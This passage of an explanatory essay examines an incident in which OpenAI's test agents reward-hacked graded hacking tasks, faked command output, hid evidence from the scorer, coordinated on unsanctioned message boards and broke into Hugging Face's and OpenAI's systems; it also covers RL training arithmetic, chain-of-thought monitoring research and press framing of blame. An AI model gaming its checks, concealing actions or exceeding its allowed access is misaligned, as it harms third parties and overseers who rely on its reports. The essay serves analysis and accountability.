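Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, even if it did nothing useful. Over many attempts, the words and steps that appear more often in successes become more likely. Salvaggio's summary, that engineers reward words that reliably lead to answers, fairly describes the result.

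The same arithmetic shows why impossible tasks are a problem in training. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The version that Wang, Yu and colleagues used discards such groups. But if the model cheats on one attempt and the checker accepts it, that attempt's advantage is about 3.9, more than twice that of each success in the first example, and the model learns only to cheat.

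OpenAI hasn't published its training method, so these numbers are only an illustration. But one of its examples fits well, because the agent that had to change the time on a social media post could only succeed by going out of bounds. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

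The parrot metaphor also fits RLVR less well, because the model learns from its own attempts, which no person wrote, and a checker scores them by whether they worked. Salvaggio writes that the model is still parroting, only with training data that companies have manipulated.

### What "high-entropy" means

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens, and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

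entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.5, "so" 0.3 and "thus" 0.2, the three terms in the entropy sum are about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the entropy is about 1.03. If it gives one token 0.999 and another 0.001, the entropy is about 0.008.

Wang, Yu and colleagues measured how uncertain a small model, Qwen3-8B, was about each next token as it wrote more than a million tokens on competition math problems. This uncertainty, called entropy, was below 0.01 at about half the positions, which means the model was nearly certain what came next. It was above 0.672, slightly less than the entropy of a coin flip between two words, at only 20% of positions. The most uncertain positions tended to be where the reasoning could change direction, with words like "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which the researchers call forks.

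Making the model's choices less random at the forks hurt its scores much more than doing so elsewhere. The researchers also ran RLVR using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Two larger models did better this way than with all the tokens, and the smallest did about as well. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse. So Salvaggio is right that a fairly small share of the words largely determines where the text goes.

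He is wrong about what entropy is, though. It measures how uncertain the next word is at a given position in the text, before the model picks one, not how much could follow that word. After "once upon a", entropy is close to zero because the next word is almost certainly "time", although the story could go anywhere from there. Entropy can be high at the position where the model picks "nope" if "yes" was just as likely.

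RLVR also doesn't produce most of the forks, although his phrase "you end up with" implies that it does. When Wang, Yu and colleagues compared one model before and after RLVR, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same. RLVR mostly adjusted what happened at forks that already existed.

All of this comes from math problems and fairly small models, nearly all from Alibaba's own Qwen family. The researchers found their one test on a different model, Llama, less convincing. It's reasonable to expect something similar inside IM1, but OpenAI has published nothing to confirm it.

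### Does writing more make a reward more likely?

Salvaggio's claim about length has some support. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert explains that models do better when they can use more computation while answering, for instance by writing longer chains of reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that training on the forks alone made answers longer and, on average, more accurate.

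| Model | Average length in tokens: all tokens → forks only | Average score: all tokens → forks only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,022 → 5,508 | 53.7% → 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,752 → 7,628 | 61.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,849 → 7,227 | 66.6% → 70.7% |

Answer length and score are only loosely related. The middle model's answers grew by 61% and its score rose by 3 points, while the largest model's answers grew by 24% and its score rose by more. On one of the six tests, the smallest model wrote longer answers and did slightly worse. We also can't tell from these figures whether the extra length caused the gains, because the training changed other things about the answers too.

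In July, agents were also more likely to end up on the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. But what they did next doesn't fit the idea that an agent writes until it reaches the reward. Agents on the main board had worked out how to compute the flags within hours, and any of them could have submitted one for full marks. They kept going for days because they thought a second check would fail them. To explain that, we need to know what they had read about the test and what they concluded from it, which we can't learn from the length of their text.

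### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the attack, OpenAI went back through its models' chains of thought, using material from millions of training and testing runs. Besides the rise in out-of-bounds probing, it found that cheating in general had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it was mundane. (OpenAI's graph of the probing covers only part of one run.)

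The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat during one of the runs that contributed to IM1, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training. It trains its models to work together using an official collaboration tool, which lets a model start a few helper agents and exchange messages with them. In rare cases, agents began to collaborate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Some had left notes in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test a system, and agents that found the notes inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behavior. OpenAI illustrates it with an invented web address in which "agent-07" gives the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19.

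IM1 also went through training while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were available. Willison had suspected something like this on August 8, before the reports came out. The first events happened while OpenAI was training a model, when there was a reward signal to learn from, and he thought this was key to understanding what went wrong.

These findings support Salvaggio's account of training more than his account of text prediction. All language models predict tokens, including those that have never broken into anything, so prediction alone can't explain why these agents did. GPT-5.6 Sol is a text predictor of similar size, yet nearly all the attackers were instances of IM1. This comparison is rough, because the share also depends on how many runs of each model OpenAI started. What OpenAI trained IM1 to do is a more informative difference, and it's the one Salvaggio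 wants people to examine.

His opponents can use the same findings. Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward secret message boards. According to OpenAI, the agents carried a habit from a setting where it was allowed into one where it wasn't, before they had been rewarded for it there. Salvaggio says that models repeat the structures of text that led to flags in the past. This might describe the agents' general strategy, but they also found flaws in Artifactory that were unknown at the time, and they can't have been repeating text about those. Training that produces a general tendency to get around obstacles, which then shows up in new settings, is close to what people like Häggström and Cotra worry about.

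The two readings are compatible, because people chose the rewards and the model learned something from them that nobody had chosen. OpenAI's own description of the attack as an "outlier scenario" that took a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" fits least well. The exact combination may have been rare, but some of its elements had been growing more common in training.

### Is the text the reasoning?

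OpenAI's findings about training come from reading chains of thought, so their reliability depends on how informative that text is. Salvaggio holds that "the language does not emerge from that reasoning, it is the reasoning."

Taken literally, this means that nothing outside the text affects the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested that claim in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

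The researchers also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. So a model can learn to reward hack without writing about it, and Salvaggio's sentence is false as written. A model does a lot of calculation to produce each token, and only the token appears in the text.

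A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can do some of its reasoning in the text it writes. This matters most for hard tasks. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was too difficult for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, the model struggled to hide its intentions from a monitor reading those steps.

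The July tasks were hard and long, and what the agents wrote usually matched what they did. One agent wrote that it would start a background program to insert the word "INJECTED" into a command's output. When it ran the command, the word appeared in the output.

The agents were also surprisingly open about cheating, probably because of how OpenAI trains its models. In earlier research, OpenAI (2025) found that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" during training doesn't stop most of the misbehavior and makes the model hide its intent. Wijk and colleagues say the company therefore tries to avoid training on chains of thought. They suggest this may be why the agents worked so hard to fake the output of their commands but didn't try to fake their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read.

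An agent can be open about its plan without giving an accurate account of its motives, though. The volunteer that tried to put off its experiment for two hours wrote of an "emotional check" and said its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget. An agent has no gut, and the phrase comes from human writing, as the parrot metaphor would lead us to expect. But the agent also named what it stood to lose, and it really had stalled.

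The text is therefore better evidence of what an agent was about to do than of why. An AI model used this kind of text to count motives among the 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, so those counts are less reliable than the record of what the agents did.

### Can a text predictor have goals?

Salvaggio's September article borrowed the intentional stance and the design stance from Daniel Dennett, who often explained them with a chess computer. We could predict the computer's next move by following the currents in its circuits, by reading its program, or by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. Dennett called these the physical, design and intentional stances. The intentional stance is often the only practical option. A player who has no idea how the program works can still predict that the computer will take an undefended queen.

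These three descriptions are of the same machine, so a correct account of the circuits doesn't rule out that the computer is trying to win. Likewise, the fact that the agents only predict the next token doesn't show that they had no goals. It would also have been true if they had given up on the first night or spent the week writing poems.

Describing the agents by their goals lets us tell rival explanations apart. Agents that only wanted test answers should have lost interest once they had their flags, but many didn't. If they were trying to get past a check on how they had found the flags, we would expect them to hide any sign of having seen a flag early and to keep newcomers from doing the same. Many did try to hide the evidence, and some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their task.

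The approach works best when an agent's beliefs and aims fit together, but many of the agents attacked Hugging Face with no clear idea of how that would help them. The design stance better explains why so many agents were in this position, because it draws attention to the impossible tasks and the long running times.

Philosophers disagree about what the success of the intentional stance proves. Dennett thought, roughly, that if treating something as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does, it has them in the only sense that matters. John Searle objected that this blurs the distinction between real and "as-if" mental states. We can say that water tries to get to the bottom of a hill, but nobody thinks it is really trying. Salvaggio sounds like Searle when he calls an agent's reasoning a "text string". In September, he sounded more like Dennett when he said it can be useful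 to ask what a model is trying to do.

The July attack doesn't settle that argument, but we can describe what the agents were trying to do without settling it. Salvaggio does this himself in the August essay. He writes that the model used Artifactory "to smuggle text and code" in and out, and that agents gave folders names that were "meant to be read by other models". Both descriptions imply a purpose. If he rewrote them in terms of token probabilities, his readers wouldn't learn what the folders were for.

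## How did the press and OpenAI describe who did it?

Salvaggio objects to treating models as minds, but he still wrote that the model smuggled text out of its test environment. It's hard to describe the attack without making the models the subject of a verb. Headline writers, who have about ten words to work with, mostly did the same. They differed more in how they presented OpenAI. The headlines below are only a selection, so they don't show how common each wording was.

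### The headlines

Many outlets presented the news as something OpenAI had said. Salvaggio quotes The New York Times headline as "OpenAI says its models went rogue and attacked a digital library." "OpenAI says" also opens the titles of stories by the German broadcaster DW, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), Fortune, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), and Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

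Other writers described OpenAI's July 21 notice with verbs that passed judgment on it. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* treats the notice as a confession, as does Moon (2026), in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, for the technology site Engadget. Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, does not vouch for it. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* passes the strongest judgment, since "blamed" suggests that OpenAI was faulting its own software.

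A few headlines dropped reporting verbs such as "says", including Nolan's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI. Later headlines covered the consequences, including Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

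The third column of this table gives the subject and verb from the part of each headline that concerns the attack. Salvaggio doesn't date the three headlines he quotes, so the table gives the date of his essay for them.

| Date | Source | Attacker and verb | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Axios | "one of its models", "caused" | Speaker and owner |
| July 21 | Kahn and Forlini, Fortune | "AI models", "broke out" and "hacked" | Speaker and owner |
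| July 22 | Scientific American | "agent", "went rogue" | Owner, confessing |
| July 22 | Fatimah, DW | "AI model", "went rogue" and "hacked" | Speaker and owner |
| July 22 | Nolan, Fortune | "models", "went rogue" and "hacked" | Owner |
| July 22 | Willison | No attacker, only the noun "cyberattack" | Owner of the attack |
| July 23 | NPR | "AI models", "gone rogue" | Speaker, placing blame |
| August 7 | Forlini, Fortune | No attacker, only the noun "hack" | The one paying for it |
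| By August 16 | The New York Times | "models", "went rogue" and "attacked" | Speaker and owner |
| By August 16 | Wired | "models", "escaped" and "hacked" | Owner |
| By August 16 | The Washington Post | "models", "went rogue" and "hacked" | Owner |
| September 1 | Axios | No attacker, only a "containment problem" | Absent |

In nine of the twelve, a model or agent is the attacker. OpenAI is nearly always mentioned, but as the owner of the models or as the company talking about them. None of the twelve has a verb for anything OpenAI did before or during the attack. In July nobody outside the company knew about the early warnings, but the notice had already disclosed that safeguards were off.

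Some headlines do make OpenAI the attacker. SmartBrief's *Escape from AI* has the subtitle "The day OpenAI infiltrated Hugging Face", though the summary underneath instead describes a model that "escaped its sandbox". ITPro wrote "in wake of OpenAI attack", which a reader who had missed the news could take to mean an attack on OpenAI.

The articles were often more careful than their headlines. Below a headline that said "went rogue", Nolan explained that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the models' limits and that the models weren't pursuing a goal they had chosen. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told her that the model "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that it "wasn't malicious".

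NPR quoted both sides of the dispute. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing the attack as an AI agent acting on its own, because "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the agent "went off and did this hack all by itself". People who read past the headlines could therefore find much of the later argument by July 23.

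CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) does not have "rogue" in its headline, but the word appears in the page's short description, which search engines and social media often display.

### Did OpenAI ever write "rogue"?

The word "rogue" doesn't appear in OpenAI's July 21 notice, its August 26 post or the main text of its technical report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the statement Fatimah quotes, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." Someone at OpenAI may have used the word elsewhere, but judging by these statements, the press introduced it and then attributed it to OpenAI.

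"OpenAI says its models went rogue" is a fair paraphrase of the notice if going rogue means exceeding one's authority, since the models left their test environment and used stolen credentials to cheat. It seems unfair if going rogue means having an agenda of one's own, because OpenAI wrote that the models went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Someone who read only the paraphrase couldn't tell which of these OpenAI had said, and might reasonably assume it was the second, more alarming one.

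The attribution to OpenAI also weakened as other outlets republished the story. In *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*, Conger reported for The New York Times that "OpenAI said Tuesday" that two of its models had gone rogue, which was her paraphrase. That title comes from a reprint by the Australian site The Nightly, whose editors kept her sentence but left OpenAI out of the headline. The Indian newspaper DT Next cut the attribution from Conger's first sentence too, stating as fact that two OpenAI models "recently went rogue".

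### Who does what in OpenAI's sentences?

The headlines condensed sentences that OpenAI wrote, though OpenAI didn't use the word "rogue". In the three paragraphs of the July notice that describe the attack, the models "identified", "exploited", "inferred" and "searched". The first people to act are OpenAI's security team, who "discovered this anomalous activity internally" in the last sentence. The notice then lists five things OpenAI was doing in response, each with "we" as the subject.

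OpenAI wrote that its deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled during this evaluation", describing the decision as deliberate without saying who made it. It did refer to itself as the actor when it described running without classifiers: "We estimate maximal cyber capabilities by running this evaluation without production classifiers".

OpenAI titled the notice "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation." The companies were cooperating, and the notice ends with thanks from Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. But the title describes only the response, so someone who read nothing else would not learn that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* called the title "somewhat laughable", though its own headline makes it sound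 as if OpenAI itself used the word "rogue".

By August 26, OpenAI had become more willing to write unflattering sentences with itself as the subject. Its post still opens by saying that the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". That is accurate, but it tells readers that controls existed before they learn which ones were missing.

In its post, OpenAI describes the missing safeguards in three ways. It says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards", that the protections "were not applied", and that "we did not extend the powerful safeguards that we deploy" for customers. Only the third mentions anyone who could have acted differently. OpenAI also writes that "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations", refers to weaknesses in "how we responded to and escalated early warning signs", and states that the incident "should never have occurred".

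Most of those admissions come well after the summary at the top, where OpenAI wrote that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true of the attack, since nobody told the agents to go to Hugging Face, but readers could easily take it to mean that people had no part in what happened. OpenAI's technical report shows that they did. On-call staff "advised" in June that there was no need to stop a run, and OpenAI "had provided the agents with shared Artifactory credentials" and "gave the agents a range of reasoning tokens". The July notice had few sentences like these about what the company did.

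The technical report's language changes in its lessons for security, where it calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI had avoided the word "rogue", but acting offensively without authorization is close to what people mean when they call a trader or a police officer rogue.

The same passage describes the collective as "successfully" completing its objectives, much as a security firm might write about a gang of human hackers. That description fits if the objective was to get into Hugging Face, but not if it was to pass the test, because OpenAI's own post shows that the attack added nothing to the agents' scores. OpenAI also concedes in the post that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and gives an example of agents getting in each other's way.

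OpenAI twice called the incident a "warning shot", in quotation marks. People who work on AI safety have long used the phrase for an accident that alerts everyone to a danger before a worse accident happens. By September 1 Axios was using it without the quotation marks. The metaphor is odd here because a person fires a warning shot deliberately and aims to miss, while nobody meant this incident as a warning and it hit Hugging Face. OpenAI added that the warning was "for us and for the world", which widens the subject from one company's test to everyone's future.

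OpenAI later collected its disclosures on one page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In the September section, the company wrote that it had "initially understood" the incident "primarily as a security issue", and that it now attributed the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A security failure is usually the responsibility of whoever runs the network, while "misaligned models" sounds like a fault in the models. The new wording still traces the intrusion back to OpenAI, though, because a model can only be misaligned with what someone wanted from it, and here that was the company that trained it.

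### METR's vocabulary

Wijk and colleagues wrote that "OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face" on an "unsanctioned" message board. "Unsanctioned" means nobody had given permission, and implies nothing about what the agents are. They put "message board" in quotation marks.

Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings the next day, described a "universal cheat" and efforts to "trick the scorer", and called the attack on Hugging Face an "offshoot" of these. Ajeya Cotra used slightly stronger language in her personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the agents' way of communicating "illicit".

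These words describe what the agents did and which rules they broke, and Salvaggio would have little to object to in them. The agents are still the subject of the sentences because the assignment was to study their behavior, not OpenAI's.

### Patel's "civilizations"

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a well-known podcast on AI, spent three days reading both reports and retold them as "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". The first lasted from May until OpenAI wiped the message board in early July. The second hacked Hugging Face. The third found what the second had left behind and targeted OpenAI from July 13.

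Patel compares the founder of the main message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He writes that agents "died" when their runs ended, and he calls those that gave up their own tasks "brave comrades". He likens the agents' failure to alert any human to the Mafia's code of silence.

Patel also calls AI training "kinda sloppy", writes that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy" about its grader, and complains that nobody independent has investigated the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Salvaggio wrote that Patel "blamed it on" the civilizations, but doesn't mention these criticisms.

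"Civilization" captures how later agents inherited things from earlier ones. OpenAI trained IM1 while the first message board was in use, and on July 19 agents running a newer model recovered code and key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. But the succession was less orderly than Patel's three ages suggest. According to OpenAI's technical report, IM1 agents were already attacking OpenAI's infrastructure on July 9, in the middle of his second civilization. The report identifies the newer model in one run on July 19 but doesn't name the model behind another run that gained root access the same day.

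Patel also had to clarify his claim that the agents took over "part of OpenAI". An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon pointed out that the machines the agents controlled were separate from the ones with access to model weights.

When readers complained that he had made the agents too human, Patel replied that their behavior is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts", meaning intention, motivation and collaboration. That is a good defense of sentences like "the agents wanted to fool the scorer", but it does little to justify his reference to Alexander the Great. We can say that agents divided up work and helped each other without concluding that about 1,200 runs over less than a week amounted to a civilization. Patel's other argument is that the agents called themselves a "collective", but they learned that word from human writing, so their use of it is weak evidence of what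 they were.

Fortune used the word "secretly" on July 21, and Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 471* that hundreds of agents "worked in secret on OpenAI’s infrastructure". (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.) There is some evidence of secrecy. One agent that Patel quotes called the board "a covert mailbox among agents", and another considered holding back a method partly to avoid a "service patch".

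But the agents wrote out their plans in text that OpenAI could have monitored, and the company found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Its responders had also identified the earlier message board in June. "Unnoticed" would be more accurate for most of July, and would lead readers to ask who should have noticed.

Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) describes Patel's "civilization" metaphor as compelling because people could understand it, and extends the comparison to Rome. It argues that civilizations are best known for conquering, but that AI models would need to become much more powerful first. To become that powerful, they would have to be useful and therefore predictable, because nobody will want models that decide "on their own" to hack companies. The article acknowledges that this may not hold, and that models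 may stay just reliable enough for companies to keep making them bigger.

That caution is justified because IM1 was never for sale, so customers had no chance to reject it. OpenAI could use such a model internally for as long as it found the results worth the trouble.

Plainer language can also mislead, and Newport's made the incident sound more ordinary than it was. He prefers "prompt loop" to "agent", and in his reply to Patel he explained the "swarm" as a routine technique in which one loop hands parts of its task to others. On September 1 he corrected this, because OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops that were not supposed to work together. He called the notes between unrelated loops the most unexpected part.

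### The October disclosures

The split between company and press wording continued on October 9, when Anthropic published a report titled "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", about cases in which Claude had done things on real websites that it shouldn't have. "Actions" could cover almost anything, and "unintended" can only mean that Anthropic hadn't intended them, since in most of the cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

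Reporters used more specific or more colorful language. A Fortune headline about one of the cases began "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip", and The Business Times wrote of "AI misbehaviour". When OpenAI disclosed further cases of its own, Fortune called them "rogue AI incidents". ABC News's headline, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", omits "rogue" but otherwise has the same structure as the July headlines.

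### One headline, three ways

The Washington Post's headline, as Salvaggio quotes it, was "OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked another company." An editor who wanted to avoid "rogue" could keep the models as the subject and write "AI agents break out of OpenAI test and hack Hugging Face". This is accurate and includes the most surprising part, but it leaves out everything people did, including running the test without the usual monitors and asking the agents to hack something other than Hugging Face.

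A headline with the company as its subject might be "OpenAI fails to contain AI agents that hacked Hugging Face". Readers would then know whom to question about the containment. But it leaves out that the agents had instructions that ruled out the hack, and that some of them refused to take part. The shorter "OpenAI hacks Hugging Face" would mislead nearly all readers, who would assume that people at OpenAI had intended the hack.

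The third possibility is "OpenAI hacking test spills over into Hugging Face". Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* has a similar subtitle, "OpenAI's Evaluation Became Hugging Face's Incident". This wording explains why a company was running software that breaks into things, which the other two barely do. But it describes the test as spilling over by itself, so a reader wouldn't learn that agents chose a target or that anyone at OpenAI could have stopped them.

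## Does the word "rogue" shift blame away from OpenAI?

Most of the July headlines named OpenAI but described its models as the attacker. Salvaggio thinks this does harm. He worries less about machines getting smarter than about "the intelligence that is retreating", meaning the people who build and run AI systems and then hide behind the results. Many others made similar but not identical criticisms. Some said calling the models rogue gives OpenAI an excuse, and some said it works as advertising. A few people on social media claimed the attack was a marketing stunt.

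### The excuse

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, says that talk of autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI, which can "absolve themselves of any responsibility" while making its models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". In an interview shared on the institute's website, she called the attack a story about OpenAI sidelining "very basic engineering practices".

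Her engineering point holds up fairly well. OpenAI's technical report lists "least privilege", or giving each user only the access it needs, among the fundamentals that are "as vital as ever". Its own agents had been sharing one set of Artifactory credentials. But Khlaaf also said basic practices could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. That's too strong, because the agents kept finding flaws that nobody knew about. Better engineering would have made the attack much less likely and would probably have helped OpenAI catch it sooner.

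Within days of OpenAI's July notice, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, accused the company of shifting blame to its model. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he paraphrased its message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." OpenAI hadn't used the word "rogue" and had admitted leaving safeguards off on purpose, so he was giving his impression of the notice rather than reporting what it said.

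Kamal Ahmed (2026), an editorial director at Fortune, argued in August that human responsibility "dissipates" if the public believes AI agents are autonomous. He borrowed the phrase "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. Earlier that year, she described a shell game in which the designer of an AI system, the company that deploys it, the business customer and the end user can each blame another.

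Responsibility is hard to assign when a bank buys a chatbot from one company that runs on another company's model. That is less of a problem here, because OpenAI designed the models, deployed them and was the only user. Apart from JFrog, whose software had the flaws, there was hardly anyone else to blame. This may be why critics focused on the risk of blame shifting to the models.

### The advertisement

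*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) made the advertising charge in the most detail. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," wrote Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University. In her reading, OpenAI attributed its failure to its models' capabilities rather than to negligence or a badly built sandbox. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program, so the victim became a user of the models that had attacked it. Klonick called this a "sales funnel" and noted that OpenAI was about to sell shares to the public.

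The text of the July notice supports her. OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart comparing how well various models carry out long hacking exercises, and encouraged other security teams to apply for access. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the notice was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

OpenAI also had a decent reason to describe what the models could do, since other companies may soon face similar attacks and need to know what to expect. But the boast was risky, because the more impressive OpenAI made the attack sound, the closer it came to admitting that a model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Platformer pointed out that this level is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches it, OpenAI has promised to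 halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Klonick quotes another security expert, Jake Williams, who asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data if the cause was a control failure in its own lab. His question suggests that OpenAI had a motive to prefer the story about brilliant models, but it doesn't show that the story led to any sales.

Calling the model "rogue" could also advertise its power without excusing OpenAI. A carmaker that announces its new engine is too powerful for the brakes is praising the engine, but also admitting that it sold or tested a car with inadequate brakes.

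### The stunt

Klonick says she is not accusing OpenAI of orchestrating the break-in. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so promotes the product it warns about. A company can use a real accident to promote its product in this way.

The word "stunt" in Straight Arrow's headline blurs the distinction between exploiting the attack and arranging it. The experts in the article accused OpenAI of exploiting it, not of arranging it.

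There is no published evidence that OpenAI staged the attack. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, the takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems and its staff's mishandling of warnings all count against the idea. Staging the attack would also have meant that people at OpenAI deliberately broke into another company, which is a much more serious accusation than carelessness. Somebody who believes the attack was staged can't also believe that OpenAI was using an accident as an excuse.

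### The replies

Platformer called the stunt theory "denialism", along with two other arguments its writer had seen on Bluesky. One was that agents have no agency, so there is nothing to worry about. The other was that the models had merely copied hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. Platformer replied that if fiction about dangerous AI helps produce dangerous AI, we should be more worried.

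The column concedes much of Salvaggio's case, granting that attributing values and intent to models "risks absolving" the people who built them. But it argues that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them, and that the attack demonstrated both. (The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.) "Denialism" is a fair name for the view that there's nothing to worry about, but neither Khlaaf nor Klonick holds it.

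Talk of autonomous models does not necessarily protect the company. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, called the hack the first cyberattack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". That description gives the models about as much agency as any headline did, yet she went on to argue that companies like OpenAI need outside scrutiny of how they use unreleased models.

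Toner wrote that the best scientists in the world don't know how to prevent an incident like this. That could still help OpenAI, because it's hard to blame a company for failing to do what nobody can do. Khlaaf says scientists do know how, but the two seem to be talking about different things. Nobody can reliably train a model never to attempt such an attack, but companies know a lot about how to block an attempt and detect it early. Toner also wrote that people in the industry had long expected an incident like this, which makes poor preparation harder to excuse.

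Politicians also used the word against the company. Representative Ted Lieu said "Powerful AI systems can go rogue" while proposing a bill with fines of up to $20 million a day for AI companies.

### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

One party's moral blame doesn't generally reduce another's, though the charge of blame-shifting often assumes that blaming the model more means blaming OpenAI less. If one person hires another to commit a murder, for example, both are fully to blame.

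Compensation is more like a fixed sum that has to be divided. If a court decides that an accident did $1 million of damage, the people responsible have to pay $1 million between them, so each wants the others to pay more. But an AI model has no money, so any share assigned to it will fall on either the company that owns it or the victim.

Describing the models as having more agency doesn't have to mean blaming OpenAI less. Readers may still split the blame between OpenAI and the models, but it would take experiments to find out.

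### Does wording change how much people blame someone?

Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky tested whether wording affects blame in *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010). About 240 Stanford students read about a woman who accidentally started a fire in a restaurant. Half read sentences like "she had ignited the napkin", and the others read sentences like "the napkin had ignited". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay about $250 more toward the $1,500 in damage, which was roughly 36% more than the second group's amount.

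In another of their experiments, nearly 600 people judged the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, in which Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume. People who read that he tore it wanted him to pay 53% more than people who read that it tore. The wording affected even people who watched the video.

These results suggest that OpenAI benefits from a phrase like "safeguards were not enabled", which leaves out who made the decision. They are weaker evidence about the word "rogue", because Fausey and Boroditsky compared sentences with and without a human agent, whereas "OpenAI's models went rogue" makes the models the agent and still mentions the company. Some caution about this type of result is also sensible. In 2011, William Hart and Dolores Albarracín reported that people saw more criminal intent when they read that a man "was firing" a gun than when they read that he "fired"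 it. Several laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016 and did not find the effect.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues described an AI art system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The agent description led people to see the system as more humanlike and changed how they divided responsibility among the humans involved, such as the artist and the engineers. In OpenAI's case, however, the humans involved all worked for the same company.

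Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) tests whether people who blame an AI more blame the company less. She asked people about wrongdoing involving AI in scenarios based on real events. In some versions she made the AI seem more human by giving it details such as a name, an age, a height and a hobby, and people blamed it more. When they had to divide the blame between the AI and the humans, they gave the company a smaller share. When they rated each one separately, the company got as much blame as in the other versions.

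The second way of asking seems closer to how people judge a news story, because readers don't have to divide blame into shares that total 100%. If Joo's result carries over, "rogue" headlines may lead readers to blame the models more without blaming OpenAI any less. But her participants judged short scenarios about a fictional AI with a hobby, not weeks of news coverage about a swarm of hacking agents. Nobody seems to have shown people different headlines about this attack and asked how much they blame OpenAI.

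### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

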